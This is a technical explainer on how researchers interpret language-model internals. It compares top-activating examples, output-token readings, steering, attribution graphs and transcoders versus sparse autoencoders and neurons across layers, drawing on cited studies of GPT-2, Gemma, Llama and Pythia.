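Suppose a feature's two highest activations are 10 and 6.5, and the word "harbour" takes 14 of the 20 slots. The gap is 3.5/10 = 0.35 and the purity is 14/20 = 0.7, so the feature passes. The table compares it with two other invented features.

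| The feature is active on | Highest activations | Gap | Slots with one word | Purity | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mostly "harbour" | 10 and 6.5 | 0.35 | 14 | 0.7 | yes |
| ships and ports in general | 10 and 9.6 | 0.04 | 5 | 0.25 | no |
| every "harbour", equally strongly | 10 and 10 | 0 | 20 | 1.0 | no |

In GPT-2 Small, 364 features passed. Of these, 331 (91%) were in layer 0, 17 were in layer 1, and no later layer had more than four.

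The layer-0 result is expected because the SAEs for GPT-2 Small take the residual stream before each block as input. At layer 0 that vector contains only the token and position embeddings, so no feature could respond to context. At layer 1 it also includes the first block's output, so the fall from 331 to 17 shows how much a single block changes.

Other measurements show the same break. Cho and colleagues compared the decoder vectors of neighbouring layers and found that 87% of features had no close match between layers 0 and 1, but only 16% had none between layers 1 and 2. They also compared the main directions that the decoder vectors span, scoring identical directions as 1 and directions at right angles as 0. The score was 0.26 between layers 0 and 1 and mostly above 0.9 after that. The change was more gradual in Gemma 2 2B, where 83% of features had no match after layer 0, 52% after layer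 1, and under 5% in later layers.

### Would a perfect word detector fail the test?

The last row of the table suggests that it would. A feature that is equally active on every "harbour" and inactive on everything else is entirely token-level, but its two highest activations are equal, so its gap is 0.

One published example confirms that the gap can compare two forms of the same word. A layer-0 feature for "follow" has a purity of 1.00, so every slot holds a form of "follow". Its gap is 0.40 because one form activates it much more strongly than the next, and it would have failed if all the forms had activated it equally.

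An easy remedy is to compare the highest activation with the highest activation on a *different* word. If the perfect "harbour" detector's highest activation on any other word were 2, its gap would be 0.8.

It is unclear how this affects the 91%. At layer 0 a token's vector varies only with its position, so features equally active on every use of a word should be especially common there. The test may therefore miss more features in layer 0 than elsewhere. But a comparison with another study of the same model suggests that it misses many in later layers too.

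### Single tokens and pairs in layer 8

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) used a more direct test in *Tokenized SAEs*, giving GPT-2 Small one token at a time, with no text before it, and recording which features became active. In layer 8, two thirds of the way through the model, 76% of the features were active on at least one isolated token. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in these SAEs mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs.

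They also labelled the first 21 features of a layer-8 SAE by hand. Nine were active on a single token, such as "told", "example" or "With", or on two forms of one word. Four more were active on a small set of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years". Cho and colleagues found only one single-token feature among the 24,576 in layer 8, apparently in the same SAE. Some of the nine would fail their definition because the tokens are only fragments of words, but that can't explain most of the difference. The 91% is best read as applying only to features that meet one narrow definition, so it doesn't show that token-level features disappear after layer 0.

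Responses still varied with depth: single tokens activated features mostly in early layers, and pairs mostly in later ones. Dooms and Wilhelm also looked for the shortest ending of each feature's strongest example that still activated the feature, starting with the last token and adding earlier ones. Features in layer 5 needed only short endings, while those in layer 10 often needed longer ones. A minority of layer-8 features did not respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these features seemed to have more interesting meanings.

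The number of token-level features also depends on the SAE's training. Some short sequences are more than a million times as common as others, so an SAE can reduce its average error a lot by devoting features to the most common ones. Dooms and Wilhelm therefore gave the SAE a separate way to represent the current token:

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec + W_lookup(t)

where a is the list of feature activations and W_lookup(t) is a learned vector for token t. The features no longer have to represent the token, only what the context adds.

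With this change, fewer than 5% of the features were active on any isolated token. The researchers also rated 20 features from each SAE, without knowing which SAE they came from, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meanings). The average rose from 1.1 to 2.9 for a standard SAE and from 1.7 to 3.0 for a more recent type. The sample is small, and Dooms and Wilhelm call the ratings preliminary. But the layer was the same each time, so whether its features look token-level or contextual can depend on how the SAE represents the token.

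### Why depth should matter

A component can respond only to information that has already reached the vector it reads. After the first attention layer, this can include information from neighbouring tokens, as in the "New York" example. Later layers can use what earlier layers have computed, so a component in a later layer might detect travel writing by combining evidence from place names, hotels and flights.

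A layer's position limits how many steps of computation can come before it, but even an attention head in the first layer can take information from anywhere in the text. The architecture alone therefore doesn't force early components to respond to nearby words, though training seems to favour this. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) measured how much of each layer's attention goes to the previous five tokens and found that the share is highest in early layers.

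Detokenization needs nearby tokens, because the model has to work out what the pieces of a split word mean together. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that early layers do the same for names such as "Beats Music".

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced this process in Llama 2 7B. They split words that are normally one token, such as "poor", into two pieces, "po" and "or". If the model reassembles the word, its vector at "or" should be close to the vector for the intact word. In a late layer, the cosine similarity was 0.91 for "po" + "or", but only 0.48 for "err" + "or".

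They then ran "err" + "or" again and replaced the attention output at "or" in layer 1 (counting from 0) with the one from "po" + "or". The late vector now resembled "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, replacing this one output closed 53% of the gap between the failed word and the successful one. For ordinary two-word phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", a similar replacement closed only about 6%.

Other pairs shared their first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". For these pairs, replacing the attention output in layer 1 closed only 1% of the gap, while replacing the MLP output closed 53%. So in this real model, as in the "New York" example, attention brings in the earlier piece and the MLP combines it with the current one.

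In twelve models from eight families, this process happened within the first 6% to 30% of the layers. It took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, the usual choice today, and five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for each position, such as GPT-2. "Early" can therefore mean different depths in different models. Busigin and Pinter could test only words that also exist as single tokens, because they needed the intact word for comparison.

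### Four stages of processing

Lad and colleagues propose that language models work in four overlapping stages:

- **Detokenization:** the earliest layers combine nearby tokens into words and names.
- **Feature engineering:** layers up to about the midpoint build up information from context but make little progress towards a prediction.
- **Prediction ensembling:** layers after the midpoint turn this information into candidates for the next token.
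- **Residual sharpening:** the last layers narrow down the candidates, mostly by lowering the scores of unlikely ones.

Lad and colleagues deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Deleting the first layer ruined the predictions, whereas deleting one in the middle did little damage. They conclude that the first layer works more like an extension of the embedding than like a normal layer, which fits the sharp change between layers 0 and 1 in the SAE study. They also found that neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens become common after the model's midpoint.

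They describe the evidence as tentative. The boundaries between stages are fuzzy, several stages can happen at once, and the stages are averages over many tokens, so an individual token may not follow them. Still, the proposal implies a useful prediction about top-activating examples. If late layers deal mainly with the next token, their components should again depend on particular tokens.

### The return to tokens in late layers

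In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) computed the share of each SAE feature's activation that falls on its 30 most activating tokens, for every layer of Gemma 3 4B. The share was lowest in the middle layers and higher in early and late ones, and other models showed similar trends. Ma and colleagues attribute the increase in late layers to a growing focus on the next token. The text consisted of mathematics problems with worked solutions, which repeat many words, so the exact shares might differ on ordinary text.

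Comparing only early and late layers would miss this curve. Heap and colleagues found a steady rise in entropy in trained Pythia models, which may not conflict with the curve because the two results come from different models, texts and formulas.

Token identity also stays in the residual stream throughout the model. Dooms and Wilhelm compared the vector at the end of a text with the vectors the model produces for each token on its own. In every layer, including the last, more than 20% of the closest matches were the token being read or a near copy, such as the same word with a capital letter. This held even for a Gemma model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. A component in any layer can therefore still detect the current token.

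Features that look highly contextual can rely on a few tokens, too. Ma and colleagues selected features from the middle and later layers of several models that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens or short phrases into ordinary web text. In the main experiments, this noticeably raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

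Most of the others also responded to wording more than reasoning. One feature in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B has examples in which a model plans its answer, but it is also active on directions for tourists if they follow a pattern like "To reach the ruins, you first need to". When a language model reworded the original reasoning without this pattern, the feature became inactive. The selection method favours words that are common in written reasoning, so these features are not a typical sample. The result is still a good reason to check any contextual label in a late layer by inserting the top tokens into unrelated text.

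### Why the counts differ between SAEs

Cho and colleagues' counts vary so much between SAE families that they can't be read as facts about the models alone. By the gap and purity test, the share of single-token features was 46 times as high in Gemma 2 9B (with Gemma Scope SAEs) as in Llama 3.1 8B (with Llama Scope SAEs). This is partly because the Llama Scope project converted its SAEs to a different activation function after training, which changed their activations and made the test unreliable.

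For a fairer comparison, Cho and colleagues switched to a test that uses only decoder vectors. A feature passes if its decoder vector is close to one token's embedding and the gap in closeness between that embedding and the next closest one is in the top 1% for that layer.

| Model | SAEs | Top 1% of a layer | Layer 0 | Highest count | Lowest count | Last layer studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
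| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | 164 | 82 | 157 (layer 2) | 51 (layer 19) | 101 |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 328 | 260 | 322 (layer 6) | 64 (layer 1) | 166 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope | 164 | 76 | 157 (layer 4) | 42 (layers 25 and 26) | 141 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope | 328 | 280 | 328 (layer 1) | 1 (layer 31) | 1 |

The highest counts are all at or near the limit of 1%, so similar numbers in neighbouring layers may come from the test itself. The drops in the count are more informative. In Llama, the count drops from about 290 features in the first few layers to 42 in layer 9 and one at the end. In the Gemma models, it drops more slowly and rises again in the last layers.

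The rise might be another sign of next-token prediction. Gemma uses one matrix both to embed the tokens it reads and to score the tokens it predicts. A late feature whose decoder vector matches the embedding of "part" could be raising the score of "part" as the next token, whether or not the feature is active on "part". Llama 3.1 8B uses separate matrices for embedding and scoring, so features that predict a token wouldn't necessarily pass the test. This could explain why its count keeps falling.

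Cho and colleagues also removed each of these single-token features' contributions from the residual stream and measured the change in its token's score as the next token. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, the score fell significantly more than it did for random features of similar strength. In Gemma 2 2B, removing features in the last quarter of the layers lowered the score 13 to 30 times as much as removing features in the first quarter, while early removals disrupted the layers in between more. In Llama, however, the largest average drop, 1.8, came in layer 1.

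The effects also depended on the SAEs. With Llama Scope, the token's rank among the possible next tokens stayed within twice its original value for at least 95% of features, measured in the same layer. With Gemma Scope on the Gemma 2 models, this was true of only 62% to 71%. Cho and colleagues compared two activation functions on one layer of Gemma 2 2B and concluded that the function alone doesn't explain the gap. They suspect other differences in training, such as the data or the number of features.

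## How do researchers find out what a component does once it is active?

The quickest method is to list the tokens that the component's output direction promotes, as Geva and colleagues did for neurons. This takes almost no compute, but it leaves out the component's effects through later layers. To measure those effects, researchers change the component's activation and compare the model's outputs. They can also trace which earlier components activated it and which later ones it affects.

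### Reading an output direction as a list of tokens

A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final residual stream vector with that token's row in the unembedding matrix, W_U. The residual stream is a sum, so everything a component adds to it makes its own contribution to every score. For a neuron or feature with output direction v, the contributions per unit of activation are

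scores = W_U v

Researchers usually apply the model's final normalisation to v first, but the following example omits this step. It uses two-entry vectors and a four-token vocabulary.

| Token | Row of W_U | Score for v = (1, 2) | Score for v = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| coffee | (2, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| road | (1, −1) | −1 | 1 |
| Monday | (−2, 0) | −2 | −2 |

A component that writes (1, 2) promotes "tea" and "coffee". With an activation of 0.5, it raises the score of "tea" by 2.5.

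The method works poorly in early layers because most of what they write is input for later layers. Suppose an early component writes (1, 0) to mark that the previous token was "New", and a neuron ten layers later detects this and promotes "York". The last column of the table ranks "coffee" first only because the "coffee" row happens to point in a direction similar to (1, 0).

A list that looks clear can also be misleading. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 whose top five tokens are all forms of "primary". The feature is active on "primary", but turning it up doesn't make the model write that word. The likely reason is that Gemma uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, so a direction that represents the word just read looks the same as one that promotes it.

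### How often examples and promoted tokens agree

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a feature whose top-activating examples are about business competition, while the tokens it promotes are about war. Neither description is wrong, because the feature promotes the idea of war in passages about business and society, as in "trade war" and "bidding war".

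Researchers compared two descriptions of each of 100 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, one based on the feature's top-activating examples and one based on the tokens it promotes. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the promoted tokens expressed a broader concept than the examples, and for another 23%, the two descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together. For the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear relation. The sample included only features for which both descriptions had passed an automatic test, so the shares may be different for features in general.

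Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tried a method that includes effects through later layers. They turned a feature up on 32 random prompts and recorded which tokens' scores changed the most. To compare the methods, they generated text with the feature turned up and had a judge use the description to pick out this text from text for two other features, where chance is 33%. For residual-stream features in Gemma 2 2B, descriptions from examples succeeded 49% of the time, those from the output direction 57%, and those from measured score changes 55%. For residual-stream features in GPT-2 Small, however, all three scored 43% to 44%. Descriptions from examples were much better at predicting which inputs activate a feature.

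Promoted tokens can also help researchers find texts that activate a feature when they have no examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built short texts for features that had never been active in Neuronpedia's data, using tokens from the top and bottom of each feature's token list. These texts activated 62% of the residual-stream features but only 9% of those trained on MLP outputs.

### Reading both sides of a feature

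An SAE feature also has an encoder vector, which researchers can compare with the embeddings of input tokens. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, do this for both sides, without running any text through the model:

input scores = W_E × encoder vector

output scores = W_U × decoder vector

Each row of W_E is a token's embedding. The input scores indicate which tokens should activate the feature, and the output scores indicate which tokens it promotes.

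Every feature gets a list this way, so Liu and Deng need to know which lists are about one thing. They use three measures:

- **Spelling:** how similar the top ten tokens are as strings, as with "http", "HTTP" and "https".
- **Embedding similarity:** the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of those ten tokens.
- **Entropy:** how evenly the scores are spread over the top 100 tokens. It is low if a few tokens dominate.

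A feature passes if it does better than a cut-off on all three, and the cut-offs are the median values in one chosen layer.

In Llama 3.1 8B, links to input tokens fade with depth while links to output tokens grow. The share of features that pass on the input side is very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model. On the output side, the share starts near zero and exceeds 50% in the last layer. In Gemma 2, both shares are high at the start, low in the middle and high again at the end. Liu and Deng attribute this to Gemma's shared matrix. The "primary" feature shows how that could happen, since a feature that detects a word in an early layer also gets a clear list on the output side.

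The shares depend heavily on the cut-offs. In Gemma 2 9B, the average output-side share falls from 50% with lenient cut-offs to 10% with strict ones, but the pattern across layers stays much the same.

Liu and Deng then checked the output lists by removing features. They set a feature's activation to zero on its top-activating passage and measured how much the score of the token it promotes most changed. In the 16 layers they tested, the median change was between 0.8 and 7.1. For comparison features that had failed all three measures, it was at most 0.13. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the comparison features only had to be active on the passage, while the other features were at their strongest there. The decoder vectors of the two groups were similar in length. Removing a feature also can't test its input list, because it takes away only what the feature writes.

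A feature's output can also change which tokens the next layer's attention heads attend to, an effect that token lists don't show. Liu and Deng measured this by multiplying decoder vectors by the heads' matrices, and found that the overall strength of these links peaks in the middle layers. A middle-layer feature with a meaningless token list may therefore still do something specific.

### Splitting a neuron's weights into channels

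For a polysemantic neuron, a single token list mixes several meanings. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, separate them with a method called ROTATE, which uses the neuron's weights alone. It relies on kurtosis, a measure of how much a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers:

kurtosis = average of ((z − μ) / σ)⁴

Here z is a token's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. If one token in a hundred scores 10 and the rest score 0, the kurtosis is about 98. If half the tokens score 1 and half score −1, the kurtosis is 1. Neurons that earlier researchers found to promote a single concept tend to have high kurtosis.

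ROTATE starts from one of the neuron's weight vectors and rotates it to maximize the kurtosis of its token scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. The result is a "vocabulary channel". The method then masks the tokens that dominated this channel and repeats the search, up to 50 times per vector.

To test a channel v of unit length, Avrahamy and colleagues remove it from the weight vector w:

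w_new = w − (w · v) v

When Avrahamy and colleagues removed a channel from the vector that gates the neuron, the neuron's activation fell close to zero on examples that matched the channel and barely changed on others. This is partly true by construction, because they assigned each example to the channel it was most aligned with. They also tested whether texts that a language model wrote to fit a channel's description activated the neuron significantly more than unrelated texts. In Llama 3.1 8B, 71% of channels in layer 18 and 58% in layer 22 passed this test. In Gemma 2 2B, 46% passed in layer 4. They suggest that early neurons are harder to separate, but only 47% passed in Gemma's layer 18, so the model may explain the difference rather than the layer. In a wider comparison, however, the method worked best in middle and late layers.

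They also combined the channel descriptions into descriptions of whole neurons and compared these with the ones Choi and colleagues had written from top-activating examples. On examples ranked 100 to 500 by activation, where descriptions based on the very strongest examples should be weakest, a judge preferred the new descriptions 63% to 69% of the time. The researchers used example passages as well as tokens to describe each channel, so the gain doesn't come from weights alone.

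### Switching a component off or turning it up

Ablation means switching a component off, usually by setting its activation to zero. Steering means turning it up, or pushing it below zero. Arad and colleagues steer an SAE feature by setting

new activation = old activation + s × a_max

where a_max is the activation of the most active feature on the prompt and s is the steering factor. They then decode the changed activations and let the model continue from there.

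Researchers give each feature an output score by turning it up with a factor of 10 on the prompt "In my experience," and measuring how much more likely its promoted tokens become. An input score measures how many of the tokens that activate the feature are also on its list of promoted tokens. In Gemma 2, features in the first half of the layers tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third tend to have high output scores and input scores near zero, and in the layers between, both scores are low.

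The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. When Arad and colleagues steered the model strongly with it, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 that promotes forms of the word "hair" has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. With moderate steering, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd with messy hair, but with too much, it only repeated "hair".

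Ablation suggests that a feature is necessary on some set of texts, and steering suggests that it is sufficient in some context (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026), but both interventions can mislead.

Ablation tends to understate what a feature does, as *Many Are My Names* (2026) argues. One reason is that other features can do the same job. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found that the model could do without any one of three features, but when they suppressed all three together, it wrote placeholder text even on unrelated tasks.

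Steering can push the model into states that ordinary text never produces. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered features whose top examples were disclaimers in which an AI says it is an AI. Under steering, one model switched to a contemplative voice and another began to write as "we". They conclude that the label describes when the features are active but not what they cause. They recommend testing several strengths, several features together, and random directions for comparison. *Many Are My Names* adds that researchers should steer in both directions, because turning down some storytelling features brings out a chat model's usual assistant persona.

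The same intervention can also have different effects in different texts, so testing a feature on one prompt is not enough to establish what it does. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect.

### How an attribution graph is built

Interventions show that a component matters, but not how its effect reaches the output. Attribution graphs are meant to trace that path for one prompt at a time. Ameisen and colleagues replace the model's MLP layers with transcoder features and add error terms so that the result matches the original model exactly on that prompt. They also hold fixed the attention patterns (how much each token attends to each earlier one) and the scaling factors used in normalisation, so that features affect one another linearly.

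The nodes of the graph are the active features, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. The weight of an edge is

edge from s to t = (activation of s) × (connection strength from s to t)

where the connection strength adds up all the direct paths from s to t, including those through attention heads. Suppose one feature has activation 2 and a connection of 1.5 to feature t, and another has activation 4 and a connection of −0.25. Their edges are 3 and −1, so together they give t an input of 2. If t's threshold is 1, it becomes active, and the graph shows that it owes this to the first feature.

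The graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues remove nodes that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. People then group similar features by hand, using their top-activating examples, the tokens they promote and their connections.

The model continues the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for the word "Digital" activate features that promote a D in the right position, and these activate others that promote "DAG". Top-activating examples alone would show that the "Digital" features are active on that word, but not that only its first letter matters here.

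Researchers can test a graph by changing a group of features and checking whether the downstream nodes respond as the edges predict. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 95 to 36 + 59. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as though it had added 9 and 9 in the last digit. But when they reversed the features for the 9, it answered 91, while the same logic predicts 92.

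Attribution graphs don't explain why a head attends to one token rather than another. "National" has little influence in the acronym graph, perhaps because it acts mainly by changing attention patterns. The interventions also kept those patterns fixed, so they couldn't detect such an effect. Liu and Deng's measure of attention links captures some of what the graphs omit.

### Cross-layer transcoders

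If several MLP layers in a row strengthen the same property, each layer's transcoder may need its own feature for it, and the graph fills up with near-copies. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. The imitation of layer ℓ's output is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec^(k→ℓ) a_k

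where a_k lists the activations of the features that read at layer k. A feature has one encoder vector but a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to, and the researchers train all layers together. Its top-activating examples work as usual, but reading its output now means looking at several directions.

The largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features. When it replaced all the MLP layers without error terms, the most likely next token stayed the same for 50% of test prompts.

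### Grouping examples by what activated them

Circuits can also make top-activating examples easier to read. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, developed a method called CircuitLens that groups a transcoder feature's examples by their causes. It draws 100 examples from across the feature's activation range. For each one, it lists the earlier features and attention heads that contributed most to the activation, and compares these lists by their overlap:

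similarity = (causes the two examples share) / (all causes of either example)

If one example has causes A, B and C and another has B, C and D, their similarity is 2/4 = 0.5. A clustering algorithm then groups examples with similar causes.

CircuitLens also hides most of the text before a language model describes each group, keeping only the active token and the tokens that contributed through attention. For example, one feature in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is active on many unrelated nouns. Hiding the rest of the text makes it clear that each noun refers to something already mentioned, or follows a word like "this" or "former".

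On average, features in layer 0 had 1.05 groups, those in layer 7 had 4.5, and those in layers 12 and 21 had about 3. The algorithm sometimes splits one meaning into several groups, so a feature can have more groups than meanings. With the usual settings, it divided a feature for colours into white clothes, green or black containers, and leftovers. A looser setting put them all in one group.

### One late feature with two descriptions

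Feature 91 in layer 21 of the same model shows why the output side matters. It activates on the word "on" and on certain verbs. Its examples include the text "work in this direction shall be conducted on" and a sentence about groups of stars that breaks off at "on". Someone who read only these examples might describe the feature as "the word 'on' in scientific writing".

Golimblevskaia and colleagues also had the model continue each text and traced which new tokens the feature contributed to. In both cases the continuation began with "the basis of". In another example, which ends with "is proposed", the feature contributed to "based on" in the next sentence. This suggests a different description of the feature, "promotes phrases about what something is based on".

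Their evidence for this feature comes from attribution. An intervention could decide between the descriptions, because they predict different results:

| Intervention | If it only marks the word "on" | If it promotes "basis" phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Switch it off at "on" in "shall be conducted on" | no special effect on "the basis of" | "the basis of" becomes less likely |
| Turn it up at "on" in "The cup is on" | the text continues normally, perhaps with "the table" | "the basis of" becomes more likely |
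| Turn it up at "are" in "The results are" | the text continues as if "on" had just occurred | "based on" becomes more likely |

The last test is the most informative, since it resembles the one in which the "primary" feature made the model write "school". Researchers would have to measure the probability of the whole phrase, because the next token after "on" is often "the" anyway, and they would learn little from a change in the score for "the".

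If changing feature 91 alone had no effect, the result would be inconclusive. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that changing a single transcoder feature rarely has much effect on the text, probably because other features have similar effects. A better test would change feature 91 together with others that promote the same phrases, and compare the result with that of an equally large change in a random direction.

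## Do sparse autoencoders and transcoders give clearer examples than a layer's own neurons?

Transcoder features tend to have clearer examples than the layer's own neurons, especially when the examples come from the whole activation range. The evidence for SAE features is more mixed. In one study that showed a reader only the strongest examples, SAE features were no clearer than neurons. Transcoder features did at least as well as SAE features in all three studies that compared them, but in one of these, most of the advantage came from features for particular words and other surface patterns. These findings are about how readable the examples are, not whether the features match anything in the layer.

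### A blind reading of 100 features

In 2024, SAEs were the standard tool, and one worry was that transcoder features might be harder to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues tested this by shuffling together 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both trained on layer 15 of Pythia-410M. They then read each feature's top-activating examples without knowing which network it came from.

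An SAE for an MLP layer usually reconstructs the layer's output, but the SAE in this test was trained on the layer's input so that its encoder would receive the same vectors as the transcoder's.

| Judgement | Transcoder features | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pattern | 41 | 38 |
| Possible pattern | 8 | 8 |
| No pattern | 1 | 4 |
| *Clear, but only a single token in any context* | *6* | *16* |

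The first row also counts the features in the last row. The difference between 41 and 38 is 6 percentage points, with a 95% margin of about 16 points either way, so it is well within chance. Dunefsky and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of feature are about equally interpretable.

The last row shows a larger difference, 20 points with the same margin. Without the single-token features, 35 transcoder features had a clear pattern, compared with 22 SAE features, possibly because this SAE had to rebuild everything in the layer's input, including which token the model is reading, while the transcoder needed only the information that helps predict the layer's output. The study didn't test this explanation or include neurons for comparison.

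### The same models and the same training data

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, ran a larger comparison with automated scores. They trained SAEs and transcoders on the same models and text, with the same number of features. The SAEs reconstructed the MLP layer's output. Both kinds of network used a TopK function, which keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so they also had the same L0.

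The scores come from the detection and fuzzing pipeline that Paulo developed with other colleagues in 2024. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each feature from 40 examples, four from each of ten equal parts of the feature's activation range. The same model then judged 50 active passages, spread over the same ten parts, and 50 inactive ones. The averages below cover about 500 features of each kind, with k = 32.

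| Model | Test | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | detection | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Pythia-160M | fuzzing | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| Pythia-410M | detection | 72.7% | – | 83.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | detection | 71.7% | – | 79.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | detection | 75.8% | – | 79.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | fuzzing | 80.5% | – | 84.6% |

On Pythia-160M, the plain transcoder's features led by 8.5 points on detection and 10.8 on fuzzing. On Gemma 2 2B, features from the skip transcoder, a variant with an extra matrix, led by only about 4 points on both tests.

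Even a 4-point lead is probably too large to be due to chance in which features were chosen. If scores typically varied by 20 points between features, the standard error of a difference between two groups of 500 would be about 1.3 points. The size of the lead is less certain, because average scores also depend on the corpus. When van der Ben and colleagues scored SAE features from Pythia-160M on four corpora, the average detection score ranged from 0.655 to 0.688, and the average simulation score from 0.567 to 0.705. Paulo and colleagues used the same corpus for both kinds of feature, so a difference in corpora can't explain the lead, but another corpus might have produced a larger or smaller one.

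Descriptions of transcoder features also stayed accurate at weaker activations, and the judge wrongly accepted fewer passages on which the feature was inactive. Paulo and colleagues read this as a sign that transcoder features are more likely to have a single meaning across their whole activation range.

The SAEs for Gemma seem to have been trained badly. In the four layers that Paulo and colleagues report, the SAEs explained only about 17% to 22% of the variance in the layer's output, while the skip transcoders explained 67% to 82%. The SAEs should have had the easier task, since an SAE's input is the same vector it has to reconstruct. But poor SAEs can't explain the main result, because on Pythia-160M the SAEs explained at least as much variance as the plain transcoders in all six layers reported, and the gap in readability was much larger there.

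### What a skip transcoder adds

A skip transcoder is a transcoder with one additional matrix, which applies to every token:

ŷ = W_dec TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec + W_skip x

This matrix can take over whatever part of the layer's behaviour is a simple linear function of the input. Suppose a layer's output is the single number

3x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − 2)

An ordinary transcoder with ReLU features needs three features to reproduce this: ReLU(x₂ − 2), ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(−x₁). It needs the last two because 3x₁ = 3 ReLU(x₁) − 3 ReLU(−x₁). One of them is active whenever x₁ isn't zero, which may be on nearly every token, and the examples for each may have nothing recognisable in common. In a skip transcoder, W_skip = (3, 0) computes 3x₁, so the only feature needed is ReLU(x₂ − 2), which is active only when x₂ > 2.

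Paulo and colleagues think that something like this happens in real models, with the extra matrix leaving the features free to represent more important things. The matrix mainly made the network a better replacement for the layer. When they replaced an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, the model's prediction loss rose by 1.23% with the plain transcoder and by 0.73% with the skip transcoder. Readability also improved, but only by one or two points.

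The extra matrix has no top-activating examples to study. It has no gate and is always on, so no passages activate it more than others. Paulo and colleagues left it to later work to determine what the matrix does.

### Adding neurons to the comparison

Instead of scoring neurons, Paulo and colleagues relied on the 2024 study their pipeline came from. In that study, SAE features scored much higher than neurons, even when a neuron counted as active only where it was among the most active in its layer.

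Anthropic had found a similar gap in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024) describes a manual reading of 50 random neurons and 50 random SAE features. The neurons were significantly harder to interpret and typically activated in several unrelated contexts. An automated comparison of 100 neurons with 100 features gave the same result. The SAE features came from the residual stream, to which all earlier layers contribute, so these tests compared features with neurons in general rather than two ways of describing one MLP layer.

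Arora and colleagues argue that recent work on circuits has neglected neurons as a baseline, and that every new method of this kind should be compared with them. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. For the two models below, they compared SAEs and transcoders that other researchers had released, mainly from Google's Gemma Scope collection, with the neurons of the same layers.

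The researchers scored plain neurons, with all their activations, and sparsified neurons. To sparsify a layer, they kept only its ten largest activations by absolute value on each token and set the rest to zero. As a baseline, they also scored a model with random weights.

| Components | Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 0.790 | – |
| SAE features | 0.782 | 0.817 |
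| Sparsified neurons | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Plain neurons | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| Random model | 0.679 | 0.656 |

Sparsified neurons scored within 0.02 of the SAE features on both models. Sparsifying closed about 85% of the gap between plain neurons and SAE features, presumably because it removes the weak activations, where neurons tend to be least clear. Ye and colleagues also scored neurons in seven Pythia models, but in six of them sparsifying changed the average score by less than 0.01. Having more neurons didn't help either. The average score of plain neurons fell from 0.73 in the smallest Pythia model, with 2,048 neurons in the MLP layer, to 0.69 in the largest, with 20,480.

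These scores are weaker evidence of equality between neurons and features than they appear. Ye and colleagues give a margin of about ±0.25 for each average, far wider than the gap between any two rows. If the margins are right, the test can't distinguish the neurons of a trained model from those of a random one, and could easily miss a real difference between neurons and features.

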